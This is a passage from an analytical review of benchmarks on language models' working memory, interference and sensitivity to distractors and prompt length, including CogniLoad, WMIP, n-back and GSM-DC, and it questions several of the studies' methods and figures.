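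The generator's rules point to a further cause, because there is a shortcut at each end. A puzzle with 20 statements and a ratio of 5% has a single needle. For *d* of 3 or more, the person's opening value is still correct at the end about half the time, either because the needle changed other attributes or because it happened to assign the same value again. At a ratio of 95%, a solver can simply report the last value that any statement assigns to the attribute in question. The last such statement is a needle about 95% of the time, so this works without any tracking. At 25% it works only a quarter of the time. (The generator's validity checks shift these odds slightly.)

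The first shortcut stops working in long puzzles because, with 250 statements, even a ratio of 5% means about 12 needles, which almost certainly replace the opening value. This fits the flatter curves at that length. GPT-5 and o3 can't have relied much on the second shortcut, since both scored below 95% at the highest ratio and were instructed to go through the statements in order. A weaker model that has lost track might still use one of the shortcuts. Applying each shortcut to the puzzles and scoring its answers would show how much of the dip the two could explain.

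### Do difficulty and length compound?

The formula adds up separate effects, so it can't show whether length does more harm in difficult puzzles. In their ICLR slides, Kaiser and colleagues report that for 17 of the 22 models, puzzles that are both long and difficult lower accuracy by more than the two separate effects combined. They also report that difficulty makes distractors more harmful. They report no detectable interaction for GPT-5 and o3 and describe this as consistent with "near-separable processing."

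The evidence for that reading is weak because GPT-5 made only 105 errors in 1,400 puzzles. Qwen3-32B made almost 7,000 in 14,000, and an interaction that is clear in that many errors could easily go unnoticed in 105.

GPT-5's failures also cluster where both settings are high. It ran out of tokens 32 times, always at *N* = 250 and *d* of 7 or more. Of these cases, 29 were among the 70 puzzles with the greatest length and difficulty (*N* = 250, *d* = 10). This can be consistent with the slides. If the analysis measures effects in log-odds, as the formula does, two separate effects can still produce a sudden drop in accuracy when both are large.

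### Is length really the main cause?

In GPT-5's fitted formula, increasing the number of statements from 20 to 250 lowers the log-odds by 5.6. Increasing *d* from 1 to 10 lowers them by 3.5, and changing the ratio lowers them by at most 1.9. Length has the largest effect, but this ranking depends on the range of values that Kaiser and colleagues chose. If the longest puzzles had contained 100 statements, the effect of length would have been 3.6, about the same as the effect of difficulty.

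The settings also add different amounts of work. By the operation count from *Beyond Accuracy*, varying *N* over its full range multiplies the work by 12.5, varying *d* multiplies it by 5.5, and varying ρ multiplies it by less than 2. The next table shows how far the log-odds fall per tenfold increase in operations caused by each setting.

| Model | Through length | Through difficulty |
|---|---|---|
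| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| o3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.5 |

For the same amount of added work, length hurts o3 clearly more than difficulty does, the two hurt GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 by similar amounts, and difficulty hurts Qwen3-32B more. The difficulty column includes the effect of the falling chance of a lucky guess, which matters most for weaker models. Much of length's larger effect in the original scores may come from the amount of work it adds.

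The meaning of "length" is also unclear, because each additional statement gives the model both more text to read and more conditions to check. CogniLoad has no version that makes the statements wordier without adding work. Raising *d* has a similar problem because it adds people, attributes, values, conditions and changes all at once, and the average statement grows from 2 clauses to 11.

Some combinations of settings do allow a cleaner comparison. A puzzle with 50 statements and a ratio of 50% has 25 needles, and so does one with 250 statements and a ratio of 10%. The second puzzle has 200 more distractors. At average difficulty, the fitted formulas predict these accuracies:

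| Statements | Needles | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 99% | 53% |
| 250 | 25 | 92% | 24% |
| 250 | 238 | 81% | 19% |

For Qwen3-32B, adding 200 distractors lowers accuracy far more than turning 213 distractors into needles does. For GPT-5, the order is reversed in percentage points but not in log-odds. So the number of relevant updates can't fully explain the effect of length. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant text, because the solver has to check every distractor's conditions. These figures are also predictions from a smooth curve, and the shortcut at high ratios may raise accuracy in the last row.

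### Answers that ran out of tokens

Some of the drop at 250 statements comes from models running out of output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out in 268 of its 350 longest puzzles and gave a wrong value in only 10. It solved 21% of these puzzles, but 88% of the ones it finished (72 of 82). GPT-5 ran out in 32 and gave a wrong value in 52. It solved 76% of the puzzles, but did slightly worse than Gemini on the ones it finished, at 84% (266 of 318).

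But the longest puzzles Gemini finished were mostly easy ones. Across all lengths, it ran out of tokens on only 10 puzzles with *d* = 1, and 70 of its longest puzzles had that difficulty, so at least 60 of the 82 it finished involved just two people with one attribute each. GPT-5 finished every puzzle up to *d* = 5 and most of the harder ones. The 88% and the 84% are therefore scores on different sets of puzzles, and neither shows how Gemini would have done with a higher token limit.

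*Beyond Accuracy* separates the two kinds of failure across all lengths:

| Model | Finished | Correct when finished | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 6,897 |
| o3 | 98% | 91% | 5,869 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 50% | 4,383 |

Gemini had trouble with the cap because it wrote so much, averaging 53 tokens per operation compared with about 20 for o3. A puzzle with *N* = 250, *d* = 5 and ρ = 50% takes about 1,125 operations. At those rates, Gemini would need about 60,000 tokens, almost twice the cap, while o3 would need about 22,000. Models wrote less per operation on larger puzzles, so these estimates are probably too high, but the gap between the two is large.

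The prompt also counts toward the token cap. The statements of a puzzle with *N* = 250 and *d* = 10 contain about 2,750 clauses. At four tokens per clause, they would fill a third of the cap before the model wrote anything. The model therefore has the least room to write on the puzzles that require the longest responses. Kaiser and colleagues caution that the completion rates are specific to this cap and might differ under a larger one.

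A higher output limit wouldn't fix every unfinished answer. In several of the smaller models, the text just before the cutoff was highly repetitive, which suggests that they were stuck in a loop. Some recorded overflows may not have been overflows, because the scoring program put empty replies in the same category. DeepSeek-R1-0528 has 62 failures in that category in the original results, including seven on the shortest puzzles. The follow-up covers 61 fewer of its runs and gives it a completion rate of 100%, so most of the 62 were probably failed calls.

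The token cap also can't explain why accuracy generally falls as puzzles get longer. Qwen3-32B ran out of tokens once in its 3,500 longest puzzles and still got only 26% right. Across the models, completed wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones, so giving up early is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors.

*Beyond Accuracy* also finds that length is the dominant factor in efficiency, which it measures as correct answers per 1,000 tokens written. In most models, efficiency falls by 70% to 90% as puzzles grow from 20 to 250 statements. This drop is weak evidence that models make more errors on longer puzzles, because longer puzzles take more writing even when every step is right. Over the same range, a perfect solver whose answers grew in proportion to the number of statements would lose 92% of its efficiency.

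### How far the link to human cognitive load goes

Kaiser and colleagues relate *d* to intrinsic load, distractors to extraneous load and *N* to germane load. The match is weakest for *N*. They argue that a longer puzzle requires sustained engagement and rewards representing the problem efficiently. But CogniLoad's statements are random, so the early ones contain no pattern that would make the later ones easier. Sweller also no longer counts germane load separately, so giving it its own setting doesn't fit the current theory. *N* is easier to defend as a measure of how much there is to read and do.

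Kaiser and colleagues call the use of *N* an abstraction and say that "load" in a language model comes from computational constraints, not from biological working memory. They also note that CogniLoad covers only step-by-step deduction, tests it only in English and scores only the final answer. Checking the intermediate values would show where a run first went wrong and whether a later statement hid the error.

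Daniel Kaiser goes further in a news release from his university, UiT, titled *What affects chatbots' ability to solve logical problems?*. He says the results show how far today's models are from artificial general intelligence. That conclusion is too broad to draw from a test of 2025 models on one family of puzzles, with a cap of 32,768 tokens.

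## Tracking several changing facts at once

A model only has to follow one person to solve a CogniLoad puzzle, so the scores don't measure how many changing facts it can keep up to date at once. Tests adapted from human memory research come closer to measuring this. Some require the model to give running totals, others to report the latest of many values or an item from a few steps back. Models have failed at all of these tasks, but rarely because the information was missing.

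### Running totals without written steps

Hou and colleagues built *WMIP* from problems like the one about Leo's score. Each of the 60 problems in the main set involves three people and three, five or seven updates, and asks for one person's final score. The model may write at most 16 tokens, and its answer counts only if it contains exactly one whole number and that number is right. Single additions and subtractions under the same limit serve as a control.

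The 18 models, the newest from late 2025, got 84.9% of the single calculations right but only 31.7% of the main problems. Every model did worse on the main problems. GPT-5.2 did best, getting 56 of 60 right with its reasoning switched off, but it too failed on longer lists. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 2 of 20 problems right.

Accuracy also fell as more of the updates concerned the person in the question, from 52.4% with one relevant update to 32.2% with two, 21.5% with three and 18.2% with four or more. A single relevant update requires only one calculation, like the control, but the model first has to pick it out from the others.

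The models did much better when updates replaced a value outright. In another set of problems, three to seven updates assigned colors, locations or statuses to three people, and the models got 90.0% right. So with short lists, they could usually find the latest value but often couldn't combine several changes. The comparison is only approximate, because these answers were words from a small vocabulary instead of numbers.

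### What the 16-token limit hides

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because it hit the token limit, so its score does not measure how well it tracks updates. On a separate set of 30 problems, it scored 0 with the original wording and 27 with more casual wording. Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B also hit the limit on at least 40 of the 60 main problems.

Raising the token limit from 16 to 512 mostly helped different models than asking for written steps did. The table shows the four models that usually hit the 16-token limit separately from the other 14. The last number in each response counts as the answer.

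| Condition | 14 models | Four models that usually hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens, number only | 39% | 11% |
| 512 tokens, number only | 40% | 90% |
| 512 tokens, written steps | 85% | 99.6% |

Giving the 14 models more room to answer made almost no difference by itself, but asking them for steps more than doubled their accuracy. Truncation therefore can't explain their low scores in the first row. The same models got 87% of the single calculations right, so the gap between one calculation and several is real.

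With written steps, 12 of the 18 models solved all 60 problems. The three smallest, with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, still got only about a third right. Hou and colleagues didn't try written steps on the lists with more than seven updates.

### One total or four

Hou and colleagues varied the number of facts more directly by asking for the final scores of one, two or four people out of twelve. Each of these people received two updates, and the others received four in total. In a control version, the updates for the people asked about went to the others instead, so the right answers were the starting scores. The control measures how well a model can find and report values, and the difference between the two versions measures how much difficulty updating them adds.

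An answer had to give every requested number correctly and in order, within 48 tokens. Nine models often ran out of tokens, so the table also gives results for the nine models that almost never did.

| Scores requested | Updated, all 18 models | Unchanged, all 18 | Updated, nine models | Unchanged, nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 38% | 54% | 61% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 51% | 72% |
| 4 | 23% | 52% | 47% | 76% |

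Models did worse on the updated scores in every row. Asking for four updated scores instead of one lowered accuracy less, from 54% to 47% in the nine models. This drop could also have other causes, because the number of updates rose from 6 to 12 and the instructions for a single score were worded differently.

The drop is also smaller than it would be if errors on each score were independent. GPT-4.1-mini got 16 of 20 single scores right. At that rate, with independent errors, it would get all four scores right about 8 times in 20, but it did so 15 times. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes in any row.

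However, asking for four scores doesn't necessarily quadruple the working-memory load. No person's score affected anyone else's, so a model could work out one score, write it down and start on the next. A rule that depended on who was leading would prevent this, but Hou and colleagues didn't test one.

### A weak link to tool use

Agents must track changing files, records and settings, so *WMIP* would be more useful if it predicted how well models use tools. Hou and colleagues compared its results with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores models on calling software functions. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

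Tau between the models' rankings on the main problems and on the overall leaderboard was 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. For single calculations, tau with the leaderboard was 0.72, or about 86% of pairs. When Hou and colleagues left out the four models that usually hit the token limit, the two kinds of problem predicted the leaderboard about equally well. The correlation may therefore reflect general ability rather than a specific ability to track several updates.

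### Finding the latest of many values

In Wang and Sun's test, the model must report the latest value in each category, which requires no arithmetic. The difficulty is proactive interference, the psychological term for older information getting in the way of newer information. Accuracy fell as older values accumulated, but the input also grew longer.

Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 categories with 125 or 350 values each and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly every value right when it had to report two, but fewer than 5% when it had to report all 46. The stream was equally long in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference.

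In a companion experiment, the stream contained only the categories in the question, and the results were almost the same. With 125 values per category, a question about two categories came with 250 entries instead of 5,750. The extra entries did little harm, so entries about other categories seem to matter mainly when the model has to report on those categories too.

It isn't clear why reporting on more categories makes each answer less reliable. The prompt names the categories before the stream begins, so a model with only two to report may be able to single out their entries as it reads. Wang and Sun propose instead that all the values draw on one limited capacity, like human working memory. They point to a similar decline when they made each value longer. With 20 values per category, joining ten words into each value brought every model below 40%.

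Similar curves are weak evidence for a shared capacity, because longer values also give a model more chances to make copying errors. A model with a 9% chance of error on each word would get only 39% of ten-word values right, even with no shared capacity.

### Model size and the first value

Wang and Sun found a modest link between model size and resistance to interference. Across 30 models, size and context window together explained 26% of the variation in resistance. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models with the same total size, and often did worse.

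In a later study of 39 models, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that parameter count explained only 6% of the variation in resistance scores. But they had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, and they listed both GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters. GPT-5 scored 99 for resistance, on a scale that runs to about 188, and GPT-5-nano scored 21. If the nano model is much smaller, as its name suggests, the analysis understates the effect of size.

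Among the four Llama 3.2 models on the list, the score rose with size, from 1 at 1 billion parameters to 87 at 90 billion. But larger models don't always resist interference better, since Llama 3.1 scored 57 at both 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 170, so at least one model from late 2025 largely resisted interference in this test.

Chattaraj and Raj asked for the first value in each category in the same streams, and every model was more accurate on these than on the latest values. With 50 values per category, the models reported the first one correctly 96% of the time on average. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest.

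Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to a built-in bias toward early text, but the two questions also differ in difficulty. The first values form a block of 46 entries at the start of the stream, with no repeats. The latest values are scattered over roughly the last 200 entries, mixed with older values from the same categories. A model can answer the first question by copying the opening block, but to answer the second it has to check that no later entry has replaced each value.

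### Telling a model to forget

People can reduce interference by deliberately setting old information aside. Wang and Sun tried to produce the same effect in models by adding instructions near the end of the stream, such as one to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 values per category, the instructions improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and they lowered it for GPT-4.1-mini. Wrong answers were also often values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to what the model was supposed to forget.

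Other wordings, such as telling the model to focus on what followed or announcing a new session, did little better. When asked to work out where the answers would be before giving them, models correctly replied that the latest values were at the end, but then made about as many mistakes as before. Qian (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, likewise finds that a stronger memory doesn't make a model better at forgetting on request.

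A fake exchange did help. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up answer attributed to the model and a new request to track the entries that followed. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per category as it normally did at 30 to 45. The old entries were still in the context, so the improvement must have come from how the model used them. Accuracy still declined as the number of values grew, and the method works by getting the model to discount everything before the break, which is a problem if some of it is still needed.

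### The dispute over n-back

In an n-back test, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 3-back test, the person must remember the last three letters in order and update that list with every new letter. In 2024 Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's performance fell sharply as *n* rose from 1 to 3. They concluded that it had a working-memory capacity of about three items, close to the human limit.

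Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, argued that weak models were doing the wrong task. They used the same sequences of 24 letters and had each model name the earlier letter it was comparing, so they could see which letter a model had used when it was wrong.

All eight models were perfect at 1-back, but four of them named the right letter at most 22% of the time in 2-back and 3-back. Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the letter one place back, regardless of the instructions. It didn't get two answers in a row right even after ten short practice rounds with immediate corrections. A person who made such consistent errors would seem to have misunderstood the task, so the errors would be little evidence of how good their memory was.

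Gemma 2 27B started 2-back correctly but began to answer as if the task were 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis put 1-back errors in its earlier answers, it became more likely to keep making them. GPT-3.5 had similar middling scores, 51% on 2-back and 43% on 3-back, which could reflect either a gradual loss of the task or a working-memory capacity of three equally well.

Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back, 93% in 3-back and 57% in 10-back. Its 10-back score was 72% when it was first given worked examples of every level from 1-back up. These results rule out a universal limit of three for language models. However, Llama's 3-back score fell to 62% when Hu and Lewis introduced the task with short practice rounds instead of the long demonstration.

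### Span tests and human norms

N-back is only one measure of working memory, and models do much better on others. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from 2024 a set of standard tests. The table compares the models' accuracy with rough human scores.

| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
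| Remember numbers while checking equations | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

Most of the models repeated 50 digits without error, while people typically repeat about seven, so these results don't support a human-like limit on storage. But a model can copy the digits from its prompt, and its advantage shrinks when copying isn't enough. Qwen2-7B repeated 50 digits perfectly but never reversed 15 correctly.

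The n-back scores are harder to interpret. A third of the letters in Hu and Lewis's sequences were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. If de Langis and colleagues used a similar share of matches, the weakest models in the last two rows showed little ability to do the task.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have large memories but poor control over them. In one test of control, the model had to classify the middle letter of a five-letter string and ignore the others. Five letters are too few to overload storage, yet accuracy was only 40–60% when the surrounding letters indicated the opposite answer, compared with at least 93% for people.

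They draw the same conclusion from a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and the player must infer the new one from feedback. Most models sorted fewer than half the cards correctly, while healthy adults sort about 77%. This is weaker evidence that models have trouble updating, because they rarely stuck to the old rule. Most of their errors fitted neither the old rule nor the new one, so the models may never have learned a rule that needed updating.

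### Storage, updating or selection?

Storage is the least likely explanation for these failures, because every entry remains in the prompt. Hou and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which adults found the same chains of arithmetic much harder when they had to recall the numbers from a memorized list instead of reading them from a screen. Models failed on *WMIP* even though it resembles the easier, on-screen version.

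Many of the errors come from selecting the wrong information. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, 56% of the wrong answers about the latest value were older values from the same category, and only 0.2% were values that had never appeared. Models also selected the wrong information in *WMIP*'s control problems, where no update applied to the person in the question and the right answer was that person's starting score. When nine of the smaller models answered these problems with a single number, it was wrong 86 times out of 95.

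In some of these failures, the model seems to apply a wrong rule throughout. Chattaraj and Raj found that when each category had 200 or more values, a model's accuracy on a given stream was usually either above 85% or below 5%. If errors on the 46 answers were independent, most scores would fall close to the average. A model that reported early values for every category would produce the low scores. Qwen 1.5 14B made a similarly consistent error when it did 1-back throughout a 2-back test.

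But selection doesn't explain every error, since the model gave no value in 42.5% of the wrong answers about latest values. Chattaraj and Raj also didn't look inside the networks, and they acknowledge that a single mechanism could produce both the first-value and the latest-value errors.

Combining changes is a separate difficulty. In *WMIP*, GPT-4.1-mini found all the unchanged scores, so it could select the right people and report their values. It still made mistakes once those scores had changed, even though it got each individual calculation right. These are updating failures in that the final value was wrong, but the model may not have been keeping a running value at all. Hou and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues, who examined the internal workings of three open models as they tracked the contents of boxes. The models seemed to gather the relevant changes when the question came instead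 of updating each box after each change.

If so, the limit is on how much a model can select and combine at the moment it answers. This would also explain why writing four separate scores one after another was barely harder than writing one.

### When writing things down helps

Written steps nearly removed the difficulty in *WMIP*'s short problems, as the theory predicts, since each written total leaves the next pass a simple calculation. They helped much less with interference. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that wrote out their reasoning, and only one reasoning version did better. Several ran out of output tokens at around 100 values per category. Token limits don't fully explain the decline, because Wang and Sun report in a later version of the paper that reasoning models with an unlimited budget showed it too.

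Chattaraj and Raj also found that reasoning models did badly at reporting latest values, but some of their results look suspicious. OpenAI's o1 had the top score for first values but only 22.0 for latest values, and o4-mini also scored 22.0 for latest values. A model would get exactly this score if it were perfect with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. Such a sudden drop in two capable models may reflect a problem with their output or how it was scored.

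A written note is also more useful for tracking Leo's score than for tracking the values in Wang and Sun's stream. After Leo's third update, the note "Leo has 12" replaces his starting score and the updates to it, so the model can ignore the earlier text. In Wang and Sun's stream, each entry already states the current value, so a note of the latest change merely copies it. Rewriting all 46 current values after every entry would keep them together, but with 100 values per category, the model would have to write more than 200,000 values. Describing the right strategy takes much less writing, but the model still has to search through the same entries.

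Written totals can also create interference. After a model writes "Leo has 17," "Leo has 15" and "Leo has 12," only the last total is correct. Three totals are easy to tell apart, but a running sum that continues for hundreds of turns leaves hundreds of outdated ones in the context.

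## Irrelevant text and longer inputs

Outdated values mislead a model because they look like answers. Most irrelevant text doesn't look like an answer, but it still lengthens the input and can put thousands of tokens between the facts and the question. Misleading content and length usually occur together, and CogniLoad's U-shaped accuracy curve can't separate their effects because its puzzles contain no plain filler. Other experiments that keep the problem the same and change only the text around it show that both hurt performance, although how much varies widely between models.

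### The same question in a longer prompt

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested five models, including GPT-4, on true-or-false questions that each depended on two facts. One question was whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian. Levy and colleagues placed the facts in irrelevant text, and average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% as they lengthened the prompt from about 250 tokens to 3,000. The real decline was probably steeper, because guessing gets half of these questions right. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the share they worked out fell from 84% to 36%.

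Accuracy also fell when the extra text contained only copies of the two relevant paragraphs, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with copies than with irrelevant text. Copies add no distracting information, so this was early evidence that length itself causes some of the loss. These models are long out of date, and 3,000 tokens is now a short prompt.

### Spaces, masks and distance

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to lengthen the input without adding distraction. They used four kinds of short problem: adding three of 50 listed variables, grade-school math, multiple-choice questions and programming. They put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. Most of the tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

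The first filler was essays by Paul Graham. To check that the models could still find the facts, Du and colleagues had them copy the facts and the question word for word in separate runs, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Mistral copied 99% of the variable problems perfectly but solved only 2% of them, down from 68% without filler. Llama copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39%. Mistral's copying rate on the multiple-choice problems, however, fell from 97% to under 70%.

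A model that can copy a list on request may still look up the wrong three variables when it has to add them. So although the models could achieve the "perfect retrieval" in the title when asked to retrieve, they may not have achieved it while solving the problems.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces. In another version they masked the filler, blocking all attention to it, so the model used only the facts and the question but treated them as 30,000 tokens apart. In a further version they put the spaces before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question. The table shows the average loss over the four kinds of problem, in percentage points.

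| 30,000 tokens of filler | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | 42 | 39 |
| Spaces between facts and question | 27 | 21 |
| Masked filler between facts and question | 35 | 17 |
| Spaces before the facts | 16 | 11 |

Essays did the most harm, so the filler's content matters, but spaces still caused losses more than half as large in both models. Attention dilution can't explain the losses with masked filler, which gets no attention weight, so the remaining explanation is the distance between the facts and the question. Models may see few training examples in which a question comes so long after the facts it depends on, and Du and colleagues link their results to earlier work that points to this kind of training bias. Losses were smaller when the facts stood next to the question, which fits this explanation.

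These tests don't quite show that length alone hurts performance. Masked filler still leaves the facts far from the question, and the model can still attend to spaces placed before the facts. Putting masked filler before the facts would avoid both problems, but Du and colleagues didn't test it. Masking may also hurt performance itself, since Llama's performance fell more with masked filler than with visible spaces.

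Larger models of the time were much less sensitive. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points, and its math score rose by 6. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so many of its responses were probably missing or in the wrong format.

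Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then receives a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. GPT-4o's largest gain on document questions from RULER, a long-context benchmark, was from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens. The method only works if the model recites the right passages. It's also unclear how much the reciting itself contributes, because the new prompt removes all the other text.

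### Distractors at a fixed number of steps

A sentence about the same people or objects as the problem may be harder to recognize as irrelevant than spaces are. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues created a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to grade-school math problems. They found that even one such sentence could substantially lower accuracy, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025).

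*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more controlled version called GSM-DC. Each problem starts as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. For example, the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets, the Science Park has one more than that, and the question is how many the Science Park has. A distractor might state that the Engineering Campus has twice as many supermarkets as the Science Park. This uses a quantity from the solution, but the solution doesn't depend on it, so Yang and colleagues can add distractors without adding steps to the solution.

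Researchers gave six models problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok 3 Beta's accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. These figures count a solution only if every written step is correct, and the share of correct final answers stayed relatively high. Some of the failures may also have been harmless, because the scoring program appears to reject any solution that calculates an unneeded quantity, even if the final answer is right. More distractors give a model more chances to do this.

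Yang and colleagues describe the error rate *E* as roughly proportional to a power of the number of distractors *m*:

*E* ∝ *m*<sup>δ</sup>.

With a δ of 0.5, four times as many distractors would cause twice as many errors. The paper reports a δ for Grok of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, and concludes that distractors do more harm when a problem takes more steps. But the higher figure doesn't match the paper's accuracy results. When the number of distractors increased fifteenfold, Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. A δ of 0.49 would multiply the errors by 3.8 and push the error rate above 200%. Accuracy clearly falls as distractors accumulate, but the fitted exponents are weak evidence that it falls faster in longer problems.

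Training can remove much of a model's sensitivity to irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on 30,000 problems without distractors. On new problems of up to 15 steps, it got 82% right without distractors but only 36% with them. The same model trained on heavily distracting problems got 78% right with distractors and 82% without.

### Longer prompts full of related facts

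Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, used similar distractors to fill prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations in a problem. Dividing the score by 100 gives roughly the number of operations the model could handle. The table gives this figure for four of the ten models they tested on long prompts, all from 2024.

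| Model | No distractors | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the decline occurred by 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the four models without distractors and the worst at 32,000 tokens, so its skill at long calculations did little to prevent the decline. Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models on the long prompts because doing so was too slow or too expensive.

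The longer prompts also contain more distractors, so these scores don't separate distraction from length. In a more useful comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested different kinds of filler at 8,000 tokens. They compared Llama 3.1 70B given the whole prompt with a retrieval system, which searches the prompt for the passages most similar to the question and gives the model only those. Retrieval did better than the full prompt when the filler was random sentences about the color of the sky or a made-up commentary on the problem. It failed when the filler came from the problem's own network of quantities, because the search could no longer separate the necessary sentences from the rest.

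Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, also set out to vary irrelevant material while keeping question difficulty constant. The Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation has 200 questions that require combining several facts, and each model attempted every question ten times. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored 0% in every condition, including the one with no irrelevant material. Because a score that starts at zero can't fall (a floor effect), we can't tell from these results how distraction affects the two models.

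Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85% in the clean condition, and its accuracy fell with a slope of −0.003 per percent of irrelevant material. If the slope measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, a prompt that was half irrelevant would lower the model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

### Depth, width and distractors in newer models

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,880 logic problems. Each problem lists rules and facts in random order and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. A rule might be that any perishable food served hot is not sour. Depth is the number of rules in the basic chain, and width is the number of extra conditions and alternatives attached to those rules. Both range from 5 to 20.

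Zheng and colleagues add up to 20 distractor rules that don't change the answer. Some copy a real rule but replace one of its properties with a new one. Others connect a property from the problem to new properties that aren't used in the solution. The table shows accuracy in percent, and each figure is based on 576 problems.

| Model | 0 distractors | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
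| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 88 | 83 | 73 | 72 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 82 | 79 | 77 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 70 | 62 | 59 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68 | 63 | 61 | 55 | 55 |

Every model did worse with 20 distractors than with none, but the best ones only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2 errors without distractors and 7 with 20. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than 21 points without thinking and less than 3 with it. It is less clear whether reasoning reduced the effect of distractors on GPT-5.4. Reasoning prevented most of its errors, but distractors nearly doubled the few that remained, from 11 to 21, while increasing its errors without reasoning by only about 40%.

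Greater depth and width hurt some models more than distractors did. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking lost about 13 points between the smallest and the largest combination of depth and width. Qwen3.5-27B lost about 9 points over the same range and about 9 from distractors.

A few answers went from wrong to right when Zheng and colleagues added distractors. They suggest this may be because distractors can also prompt deeper thinking. But they collected only one response per problem and used random sampling for most of the models, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt at the same prompt.

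The 20 distractor rules also made the prompts about 600 tokens longer. To test whether length was the cause, Zheng and colleagues took the problems without distractors and added 600 tokens of text labeled as unimportant. They ran this control only on Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy had dropped the most. Its accuracy was 75.7% with the padding, compared with 76.7% without it and 50.3% with the distractor rules. In this test, nearly all of the loss came from the content of the distractor rules rather than the added length.

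The control doesn't cover long inputs. QMFOL's prompts average about 860 tokens, so the near-perfect scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are little evidence of how well these models handle long documents.

### Why padding hurt in one test and not in the other

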